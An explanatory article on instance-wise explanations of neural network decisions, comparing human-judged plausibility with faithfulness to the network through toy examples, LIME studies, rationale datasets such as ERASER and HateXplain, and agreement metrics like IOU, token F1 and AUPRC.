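# Instance-Wise Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

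## What it means to explain one decision by another representation

An instance-wise explanation accounts for a neural network's decision on a single input (the "instance") and need not hold for any other. It is a second, usually simpler, description of that input. For a photograph, it might be the same photograph with one region highlighted. For a loan application, it might be a short list of the entries that counted against the applicant, and for a review, two underlined words.

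People want simpler descriptions because the full computation is unreadable. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Printing all of them would give a complete explanation that helped nobody. The law also sometimes requires a shorter explanation. American creditors who turn down an applicant must send a notice with the principal reasons, and according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

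Researchers disagree about what makes such an explanation good. Some judge it by whether people find it convincing or would have given it themselves. Others want it to describe accurately what the network did, or to identify a part of the input that is enough to produce the same output. Still others judge it by what a reader can do with it, or hold that the network should compute its output through the explanation. *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (revised in 2020), gives an early definition that rests on people's judgement and is precise enough to test.

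### Two networks and one review

A neural network can be treated as a function f. It takes an input x, a list of s₁ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel or a mark for each word that occurs in a text, and returns a score for each possible label. It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and, in one of the most popular designs, replaces a negative result with zero. The decision is the label with the highest score.

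For example, a review might have three features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feature a is the word "brilliant", b is the word "moving", and c is a tag the website attaches. All three are present in this review, so x = (1, 1, 1). Two networks each score how positive the review is, and each network's "negative" score is 1 minus its "positive" score.

- Network A computes a + b − ab, which equals 1 whenever at least one of the two words appears.
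- Network B computes c. It responds to the tag and to nothing else.

Both networks output 1, meaning "positive". A person marking the reason for that label would mark {a, b}, the two words of praise. Training can produce something like network B if the tag happens to accompany favourable reviews in the data. The two networks agree on only four of the eight possible reviews. Without the tag, this same review still gets 1 from A but gets 0 from B. The single output of 1 doesn't show this difference, but an explanation of the decision should.

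### The definitions of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues divide explanation into two steps. The extraction step obtains an intermediate representation, for instance three numbers that say how much each feature of the review counted. The exhibition step presents that representation so that people can take it in, for instance by shading the words. Their survey concentrates on extraction, and their definition belongs to that step. Given a network f and an input x with s₁ numbers, an instance-wise explanation

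expl(f, x)

is another representation of x, a list of t numbers with t ≤ s₁. They add, in words, the expectation that it carries "simple, yet essential, information" that helps the user understand the decision f(x).

To say when an explanation is a good one, they bring in a scoring function. Let e stand for any candidate explanation. Then eval_H(x, e) is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for people's judgement of e as an explanation for x, and higher is better. Their illustration is a picture with different parts highlighted: people can look at the highlighted versions and rank them. An explanation is valid if

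eval_H(x, expl(f, x)) > 1 − ε

for a chosen positive number ε. With ε = 0.1, people have to score it above 0.9.

An instance-wise explanation covers one decision. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from model explanation, which replaces the whole network with a simpler model that a person can follow and use for prediction, at some loss of accuracy. (They also define a third kind, which uses information theory to study how a network changes during training.) A model explanation of network A would be the rule "positive if either word of praise appears", and it would have to apply to all eight reviews. Some methods fit a separate simple surrogate model around each input. Huang and colleagues count these as instance-wise because the surrogate changes from one input to the next. The distinction is not entirely clear, since their summary lists one rule-finding method as a model explanation but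 gives its scope as local.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) treats the local surrogate itself as the explanation, defining a local explanation at an input as a model of low complexity that makes few errors within some distance r of that input. The choice of r can determine which features the explanation includes. If distance is the number of features that differ and r = 1, the neighbourhood of the review contains the review itself and the three versions with one feature deleted. Network A outputs 1 on all four, because deleting one word of praise leaves the other. The simplest accurate surrogate for A is therefore the constant 1, which uses no features. At r = 2, both words of praise can be deleted together, so the surrogate has to include them.

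### The forms an explanation can take

The most common form is an attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. For network B, the natural attribution is (0, 0, 1). For network A, a method that shares the credit equally would return (½, ½, 0). A rationale is a selected part of the input with no scores attached, such as {a, b}. Shanklin and colleagues treat the two together because practitioners often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the k features with the highest scores. This discards information, since with k = 2 the attributions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both become {a, b}.

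A synthesised input is a picture that a program generates to show something about the network. Huang and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Erhan and colleagues that starts from some image and alters it step by step to raise the activity of one chosen unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2015 method instead searches for an image that produces nearly the same internal values as a given image. If many different images produce nearly the same values, the network has dropped the details on which they differ. Here the explanation has as many pixels as the input, so t = s₁.

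Explanations can also be text. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates natural-language explanations, which are free prose about a decision, from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer. In an older example, from *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) quote an explanation for a picture of broccoli that the thing is green, with a flowering head and a thick stem. Text fits the definition of Huang and colleagues badly, because a sentence is not a list of at most s₁ numbers unless someone encodes it as one, and for a review with three features almost any sentence is longer than the input. Text can also include information that is not in the input, such as general knowledge about broccoli.

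### What the definitions let through

Besides being "another representation", expl(f, x) has only one formal requirement, a limit on its size, which excludes very little. The constant vector (0, 0, 0) has three entries, so it qualifies as an explanation of every decision of every network on every review. The input itself is also small enough, and if "another" rules out an exact copy, the input in reverse order still qualifies.

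A constant carries no information about x, so it could fairly be ruled out as a representation of x, although Huang and colleagues leave "representation" undefined. But requiring a representation to carry information about x is not enough, because a scrambled photograph keeps all the information in the original and explains nothing. Requiring t to be strictly smaller than s₁ would not help either. It would exclude synthesised images and every attribution with one score per pixel, both of which the survey is meant to cover, and still allow a constant vector of length two.

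The human score therefore has to rule out poor explanations. It rules out some, since nobody would rate (0, 0, 0) or a scrambled photograph highly. But eval_H(x, e) depends only on the input and the explanation, not on the network f.

Suppose an explanation method returns {a, b} for both example networks, and people score that rationale 0.95. With ε = 0.1, it is a valid explanation of both networks' decisions, but it is false for B, which ignores both words. Now suppose another method returns {c} for B, which is exactly right. People who see a website tag given as the reason a review is positive might well score it 0.1, which would make the explanation invalid.

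The definition includes f through expl(f, x), but it doesn't require the explanation method to examine the network. A method that does examine it will produce different explanations for A and B, which people then score. But a program that underlines every word a dictionary lists as praise, without ever running f, would return {a, b} here and score 0.95 for any network. The definition also omits the network's output, so {a, b} would still score 0.95 if the network had called the review negative. Anyone running a real study would show people the label, which fixes this second problem, but the label can't distinguish A from B because it is the same for both.

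The threshold poses a smaller difficulty. Huang and colleagues describe eval_H as a ranking, which only puts explanations in order, but whether a score exceeds 1 − ε depends on its numerical value. Two groups of people could rank the explanations identically, while one group gives the best explanation 0.97 and the other, being stricter, gives it 0.80. At ε = 0.1, that explanation is valid for the first group but not for the second.

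Huang and colleagues treat the human ranking as the ground truth but say it is "hard to approximate". They compare it with measuring how similar two images look to a person, for which researchers make do with simple distance formulas. Any experiment has to replace eval_H with a particular question put to a sample of people, and the choice of people affects the scores. A radiologist and a patient will score the same highlighted scan differently. Gilpin and colleagues also cite Herman's warning that human ratings are biased towards simpler descriptions, so a researcher who relies on them may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

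*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) makes both missing items explicit. It defines an explanation as a representation of the model, whereas Huang and colleagues define it as a representation of the input. The representation is always in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model counts as explainable only if such a representation exists that is accurate to the model, understandable to the audience and fit for the purpose. This definition specifies what the explanation must be accurate about, but checking that accuracy is harder. Huang and colleagues noted that the field had no consistent definition of interpretability and hoped that their own definitions would help towards one.

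### Tying the explanation to the network's internal state

Wolf and colleagues instead define an explanation as g(x, f(x)), which combines the input x with the output f(x), where g is specific to one network. They hope that people will understand the explanation, but say that this understanding cannot be formalised. They do formalise the link between the explanation and what goes on inside the network.

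Split the network into two stages. The early layers turn the input x into an internal representation r(x), and the remaining layers turn r(x) into the output. The representation r is consistent with the explanation function g if similar explanations occur only where the internal representations are similar too. In symbols, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ and any ε > 0,

if |g(x₁, f(x₁)) − g(x₂, f(x₂))| ≤ ε, then |r(x₁) − r(x₂)| ≤ β(ε),

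where β(ε) says how much internal difference the definition tolerates at that level of similarity. (The letter ε here is a distance between explanations and has nothing to do with the human threshold.) The reverse implication, from similar internal representations to similar explanations, has its own name: r is then explainable with respect to g.

Wolf and colleagues prove that if one layer is consistent with g, so are the layers after it, provided each of those layers stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Each layer multiplies the tolerance by its factor. If β(ε) = 0.2 at some layer and the next two layers can each triple a distance, the tolerance two layers later is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. In a deep network, the guarantee can become too loose to be of much use.

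The condition can distinguish the two example networks because it compares explanations across inputs. Let the explanation be the pair of values (a, b) and, since these networks are so small, let r be the output itself. The full review (1, 1, 1) and the review without its tag (1, 1, 0) then have the same explanation, (1, 1). Network A outputs 1 for both, and it gives the same output for any two reviews with the same a and b. Network B outputs 1 for the full review and 0 for the other. Its outputs differ by 1 although the explanations are identical, so B fails the condition for any β smaller than 1.

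How much this achieves depends on β(ε), which Wolf and colleagues do not require to shrink as ε does. Because the outputs of A and B never differ by more than 1, every explanation passes if β is always 1, including the constant vector. Requiring β to go to zero along with ε would correctly rule out the constant vector for both networks.

Including the output in the explanation creates a second loophole. Suppose the explanation is (a, b, f(x)), the two words together with the score. For network B, the two reviews have the explanations (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which differ by exactly as much as the outputs do. Network B therefore passes, even though the explanation shows two words that B never uses.

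Wolf and colleagues' notion of a valid explanation, which doesn't depend on human scores, has a similar problem. They call g valid if someone could recover the network's output from the explanation with little error. The function g(x, f(x)) = f(x), which just repeats the label, is therefore perfectly valid. For networks with two labels, they also prove that a valid explanation is complete, which roughly means that information in the input unrelated to the explanation cannot predict the output well. So "it is positive because it is positive" is both valid and complete. A human judge would reject it at once, which is some reason to make human judgement part of the definition, though not all of it.

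### Plausibility and faithfulness

These two concerns are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The score eval_H measures plausibility. Wolf and colleagues' condition is meant to capture one part of faithfulness, but it has the gaps just described.

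Plausibility also commonly means how well a model's rationales align with the words that human annotators marked, as in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection. An explanation that is plausible in one sense is usually plausible in the other, but not always. A person who would mark {a, b} in the review may be satisfied with {a} alone, even though it matches only half of their marking.

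The definition of faithfulness also varies slightly between authors. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour for a particular input. The difference would matter for two networks that gave the same outputs on every possible input but computed them differently, but it doesn't matter for A and B, because their outputs differ once the tag is removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers share the general idea but that it is "incompletely specified", so different tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

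In the running example, {a, b} is a plausible and faithful explanation of network A. For network B, it is just as plausible but unfaithful, while {c} is faithful but would convince hardly anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg give a realistic case in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations. Its sentences will sound right because it learned to imitate those explanations, but nothing guarantees that they describe the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the point to today's language models. A convincing rationale shows that the model can generate rationales, but it does not show what produced the decision.

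How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who is reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

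## The view that a good explanation is one people agree with

Despite this danger, there are good reasons to judge an explanation by whether people agree with it. Its purpose is to help someone understand a decision. Huang and colleagues compare explaining a neural network to writing a product's manual, or the report investigators produce after the product behaves unexpectedly. A manual is bad if none of its readers can follow it, even if it is accurate.

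Researchers also have little else to compare an explanation with. They can check a network's labels against the correct labels, but a dataset doesn't come with correct explanations of a network's decisions. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) attributes the lack of consensus on how to evaluate explanations to this missing ground truth. But researchers can collect people's own explanations once and compare any number of networks' explanations with them.

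The best argument for the view is that people who know a subject can recognise a bad reason even when the label is right. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recall a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in its training data only because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and would spot the error in any explanation that listed asthma as a sign of lower risk. Testing the model on more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

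### What people noticed in the LIME studies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this argument on people. Their method, LIME, scores words or image patches by fitting a simple model around one input. They applied it to a classifier that sorted online discussion messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier, a support vector machine rather than a neural network, labelled 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one decision gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

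Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a second version after removing many such features by hand. It scored lower than the original on the test messages, at 88.6%, but higher on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects that they had collected separately, at 69.0% against 57.3%. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, which version would do better in the real world. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both versions for six messages, with six words per explanation. The workers were good at picking the second version, even though choosing by test accuracy would have favored the original.

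Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the results to new workers, for three rounds in all. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of marking and did much better on the web pages. With the better method of choosing messages, the workers removed about 200 words per classifier, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those.

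For images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on features from Google's Inception network. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its decisions, including a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten decisions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

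The sample is small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The study also didn't include a trustworthy classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people keep trusting one. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to account for the rise from 12 to 25.

In both studies, however, the useful explanation was one that people disagreed with. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but LIME was right to highlight it because the classifier used it. If Ribeiro and colleagues had graded explanation methods by agreement with people, LIME would have scored lower here than a method that always outlined the animal. Their studies show that people can use their own knowledge to judge a classifier, provided the explanation describes it accurately. Using agreement to judge the explanation itself goes beyond what the studies show. Ribeiro and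 colleagues accept the need for accuracy, since they require an explanation to match the classifier's behaviour near the input.

### Asking people for their own explanations

Researchers who take that step usually begin by collecting human rationales, the parts of an input that people mark as the reason for its label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets with such markings. Their average input length ranges from 16 words, for a set of sentence pairs, to nearly 4,800, for a set of articles about clinical trials.

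In several of these datasets, the original annotators had marked enough evidence to support the label but not all of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive markings on some of the test data. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews at $8.50 an hour, taking about five minutes per review, and four medical professionals marked 125 of the trial articles, taking about half an hour per article. The original markings cover about 7% of the text in the film reviews set aside for validation, while exhaustive markings cover 19% in a sample of 50 reviews. An explanation that found every relevant phrase would therefore seem to include too much text when compared with the original markings.

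The sentence pairs come from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added explanations to an existing dataset of about 570,000 pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The 6,325 workers saw the correct label and highlighted the words they considered essential to it. They then wrote a one-sentence explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

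The highlighting rules depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight only words in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues intended these rules to prevent confusion between the two sentences, and the rules probably did. But because of the rule for neutral pairs, any premise word that a network's explanation highlights in such a pair counts as a mistake, even if the worker thought the word mattered.

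For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post on average, while posts in the whole dataset average 23 words. Normal posts have no highlighted words, so agreement on the highlighting is undefined for them. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts for which a model's label differed from the dataset's, and judged 335 of them problematic.

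Highlighting a region of an image is slower, and it is less clear where the region should end. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) instead showed people a blurred photograph with a question about it, such as how many players are visible, and let them sharpen parts of the photograph by rubbing with the mouse. The places a person sharpened form a human attention map.

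Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and tested each by asking a second group to answer the question from the partly sharpened picture.

- In the first version, people saw only the blurred picture and the question, and had to find the answer themselves. They often stopped too early, for instance after finding two of three players. The second group answered 75.2% of the questions correctly.
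- In the second, people also saw the correct answer, and sharpened as little as possible while leaving someone else able to answer. The second group's accuracy rose to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% that people reach with the original photograph.
- In the third, people saw the answer and the sharp photograph as well. This gave them the most information, but accuracy fell to 71.2%, perhaps because it is hard to imagine not having seen the original.

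They used the second version to collect maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation questions from about 800 workers.

The workers in all these projects explained why a label or answer is correct, not why a network produced its output. When a network gets the label wrong, comparing its explanation with theirs means comparing reasons for different conclusions.

### Measuring agreement

The most direct measure is a rating. If m people score an explanation e of an input x between 0 and 1, the average

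(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m

is a natural estimate of eval_H(x, e), the human score in the definition of Huang and colleagues. A rater can also give partial credit. Camburu and colleagues graded written explanations as k/n when they contained k of the n points that a full answer needed. One of their networks chose a label and then generated a sentence to justify it. Among the first 100 test pairs it labelled 80 correctly, and its explanations for those earned 34.68% of the available credit.

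Each new network needs new ratings, so researchers would like a formula that scores explanations automatically. For free text, such a formula can be badly misleading. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The network's explanations scored 22.40 against two human explanations, and a third human explanation scored 22.51 against the same two. The network scored almost as well as a person even though two thirds of what it wrote was wrong, so Camburu and colleagues stopped relying on BLEU.

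Formulas are more useful for rationales, where both sides choose from the same words. Let R be the set of words in the network's rationale and H the set that people marked. Intersection over union is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

IOU = |R ∩ H| / |R ∪ H|

Token F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the network's words that people marked too, P = |R ∩ H| / |R|, and recall is the share of the human marking that the network's rationale includes, Q = |R ∩ H| / |H|. Then

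F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q)

In the example review, people mark the two words of praise, so H = {a, b}. If a method returns only R = {a}, the sets share one word out of two, so IOU = 1/2. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 = (2 × 1 × ½) / (1 + ½) = 2/3. Returning all three features, including the website's tag, raises IOU to 2/3 and F1 to 4/5. Missing one word of praise therefore lowers both scores more than including one irrelevant tag, though most readers would not consider it the worse error. The correct explanation of network B, {c}, scores zero on both measures.

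For a single rationale, the two measures always rank explanations the same way, since F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU). Their rankings can differ over a whole dataset because DeYoung and colleagues count a passage in the network's rationale as a match only if its IOU with some human passage is more than 0.5, then compute an F1 score (IOU F1) from the matches. If {a, b} counts as one human passage, {a} has an IOU of exactly 0.5, so it isn't a match and the IOU F1 is 0. If the two words count as separate passages, {a} matches one of them perfectly and the IOU F1 is 2/3.

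On HateXplain the measures do disagree. Mathew and colleagues compared, among others, BERT, a widely used language network, and CNN-GRU, an older and smaller design. BERT's explanations had the higher token F1, at 0.497 against 0.385, but the lower IOU F1, at 0.130 against 0.167. Either network could therefore come out as the one that agrees better with people. (They took BERT's explanations from its attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word counts in a weighted sum, and CNN-GRU's from LIME.)

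Both measures need a rationale, so an attribution has to lose its scores first. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this. It starts with the highest-scoring word, adds the others in order of score and recomputes precision and recall each time. The area can be computed by adding up each rise in recall multiplied by the precision at that point. Take the attribution (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which ranks "brilliant" first, the tag second and "moving" last:

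- With a alone, precision is 1 and recall rises from 0 to 1/2, which adds 1/2.
- With a and c, recall stays at 1/2, which adds nothing.
- With all three, precision is 2/3 and recall rises to 1, which adds 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The total is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order matters, so (0.9, 0.01, 0.02) would get the same result.

An AUPRC score is hard to interpret unless we know what a poor explanation would score. The attribution (0, 0, 1) ranks the unmarked tag first and still scores 2/3, because people marked two of the three features and the ranking eventually includes both. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report the AUPRC of random attributions. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random attributions 0.259. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME scored 0.544 and random attributions 0.594. So LIME did worse than chance on the questions, even though its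 score there was almost double its score on the reviews.

For images, the simplest measure is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) describes. The explanation is a map of scores over the picture for one kind of object, such as a dog. The highest-scoring point counts as a hit if it falls within the dataset's box or outline for such an object, and accuracy is the percentage of hits. This needs very little processing and works for almost any kind of map. But the object's location is not always the reason for the label. LIME's explanations of the husky classifier would count as misses because they point at the snow.

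Das and colleagues compare whole maps. They shrink the human map and the network's map to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, rank the 196 cells in each from most to least attended, and correlate the two rankings. Without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of cell i. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With only three cells, swapping the top two gives 1 − 6 × 2/24 = 0.5.

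The attention maps of the networks they tested correlated with human maps at 0.25 to 0.26 on average, while different people's maps correlated with each other at 0.62. Das and colleagues conclude that the networks do not attend to the same places as people. But a fixed map that is brightest in the middle, whatever the picture or question, reached 0.46, because photographers put important things in the middle and people ask about them. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps without this central tendency, the best network's correlation fell to 0.11. The correlation for a model of where people look when they view a picture without a question fell from 0.50 to −0.06. The networks' maps therefore have only a little in common with human maps beyond an emphasis on the centre.

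### Training a network towards human rationales

If human rationales show which reasons are good, a network could learn from them during training. Ross and colleagues do this by marking what the network should ignore. For an input with features x₁, x₂ and so on, a person sets A_d = 1 if feature d is irrelevant to the label and A_d = 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

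added up over all the inputs, along with a standard term that keeps the network's parameters small. In the first part, ŷₖ is the network's score for label k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, so this part penalises wrong answers. The derivative in the second part measures how much the log scores change when feature d changes slightly. Multiplying by A_d removes every feature that nobody marked as irrelevant. The number λ₁ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers.

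The example networks need a small change here, because the logarithm of a score of 0 is undefined. The softened network B gives a positive score of 0.1 + 0.8c, and the softened network A gives 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab). On the full review both output 0.9, so both have the same penalty for wrong answers, about 0.11. Suppose someone marks the tag c as irrelevant. A's score doesn't depend on c, so its second penalty is zero. For B the derivative is 0.8/0.9 − 0.8/0.1 ≈ −7.1, which gives a penalty of about 51 before multiplication by λ₁. Training favoured neither network before the mark, but now it strongly favours A.

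Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because even a relevant feature can have a tiny derivative when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that derivative should be. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the features marked as irrelevant, since whoever marked them may be wrong.

Ross and colleagues first tried this on small artificial pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or only 50 if every training step included some of them. In a harder test, they added a grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated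 the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test, where it scored 96% when the pictures had no squares. They report that penalising the network for relying on the squares overcomes the problem.

They argue that constraining the explanations should improve the network's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. This condition is easier to defend for derivatives than for many other kinds of explanation, because derivatives measure how the network responds to small changes.

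Mathew and colleagues trained attention weights instead. They averaged the workers' markings of each post into a target, or spread the target evenly over all the words if the post was normal, and penalised the network when its attention differed from the target. This raised the AUPRC of a small recurrent network's attention weights from 0.64 to 0.84 but lowered BERT's from 0.78 to 0.63, even though the training pushed attention in BERT's last layer towards the human markings. Both networks became about one percentage point more accurate. Mathew and colleagues do not explain the fall in BERT's AUPRC, but they had chosen the strength of the penalty for its effect on classification rather than on agreement with people.

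Another approach gives the network a second task, predicting which words people marked. Since people mark few words, a network could do quite well by predicting "unmarked" every time. Nguyen and colleagues, who work on tweets about disasters, correct for this by multiplying each word's error by n/n_j, where n is the number of words in the tweet and n_j is the number with the same marking. In a tweet of 20 words with 4 marked, the error on a marked word is multiplied by 5 and the error on an unmarked word by 1.25, so the two groups have equal total weight.

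Training of this kind may not help explanations equally for posts about different groups of people. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tested this on HateXplain, which records whom each post targets. They compared BERT, a similar network called RoBERTa, and a version of RoBERTa with two extra tasks. One task is to predict the human rationale. The other is adversarial: a small added network tries to guess the targeted group from RoBERTa's internal representation, and training alters that representation so that the guess fails. The full loss is

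L = L_task + 0.5 L_adv + 0.2 L_rat

where L_task covers the labels, L_adv the guesses about the group and L_rat the rationales.

Talukdar and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the human markings with attributions for the network's classification decisions, which they computed with two established methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They did not use the rationales that the network had learned to predict. They averaged AUPRC within each of eight target groups and defined the explanation fairness gap as the highest group average minus the lowest. With Integrated Gradients, AUPRC on test posts was 0.51 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.58 for the version with both extra tasks. The gap fell from 0.08 to 0.06 to 0.03 across the same three networks, though BERT's may have been wider, because its group averages run from 0.47 for refugees to 0.58 for women, a difference of 0.11. SHAP gave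 lower AUPRC scores but the same ranking of the three networks.

They also trained RoBERTa with each extra task separately. The AUPRC and gap figures below use Integrated Gradients.

| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 0.756 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversary | 0.759 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

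On these figures, training on people's rationales accounts for most of the improvement in agreement, but by itself it did little to even out the explanations across groups. The adversary accounts for most of the reduction in that gap.

The differences are small, however, and some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. The accuracy of RoBERTa trained on labels only is 0.748 here but 0.692 in the main comparison. In that comparison, the full version also trained for 20 passes through the data and the other two networks for 10, so some of the full version's advantage may come from longer training. The two smallest groups, refugees and Caucasians, have about 1,300 entries each against nearly 7,500 for Africans, which makes their averages less certain. A separate series of runs varied the strength of the adversary. The run with the adversary switched off should match the table's second row,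 but its AUPRC is 0.55, the same as for training on labels only. If that figure is correct, training on human rationales did not improve the explanations' agreement with people.

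## The view that an explanation must be faithful to the network

American lenders have to explain refusals partly because lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination. Lenders who must state their reasons should be less willing to act on forbidden ones. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. Otherwise a lender that rejected someone because of a protected characteristic could name something innocuous, such as a short credit history, and the applicant might well believe it. Clinicians checking whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence and developers looking for the cause of an error also need to know the actual reasons for a decision.

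### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the network well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations for a dataset and compare a method's explanations against them.

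They also reject human-provided labels and rationales as a standard, because these reflect what the network should have done, and an explanation must also account for the network's mistakes. An explanation that sounds right can hide such mistakes, which is the danger the judge faces in their reoffending example.

Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the highlights than without them. But the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any output.

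The argument about judging holds for networks that nobody understands, but there is an exception for networks that people built to decide in a known way, such as networks A and B. People can test an explanation method on these networks using their knowledge of how the network decides, rather than their sense of what a good reason would be.

### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers therefore test explanations against the network's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests, which they set out without endorsing them.

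The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Researchers have used this to discredit explanation methods by training a second network to copy the outputs of the first while producing different explanations. The assumption also implies that an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a surrogate model, should make the same ones as the network. The assumption is doubtful as a general truth, because two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result.

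According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. An explanation should then change little when the input and output change little. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in an explanation within a given distance of the input. They note that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible result, so the measure can detect instability, but a good result doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change even when the input changes little and the output stays the same. If someone deletes "moving" from the example review, network A still outputs 1, but its reason changes from two words of praise to one.

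The linearity assumption, which would justify an attribution, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Network A violates this assumption because the contribution of one word of praise depends on whether the other is present.

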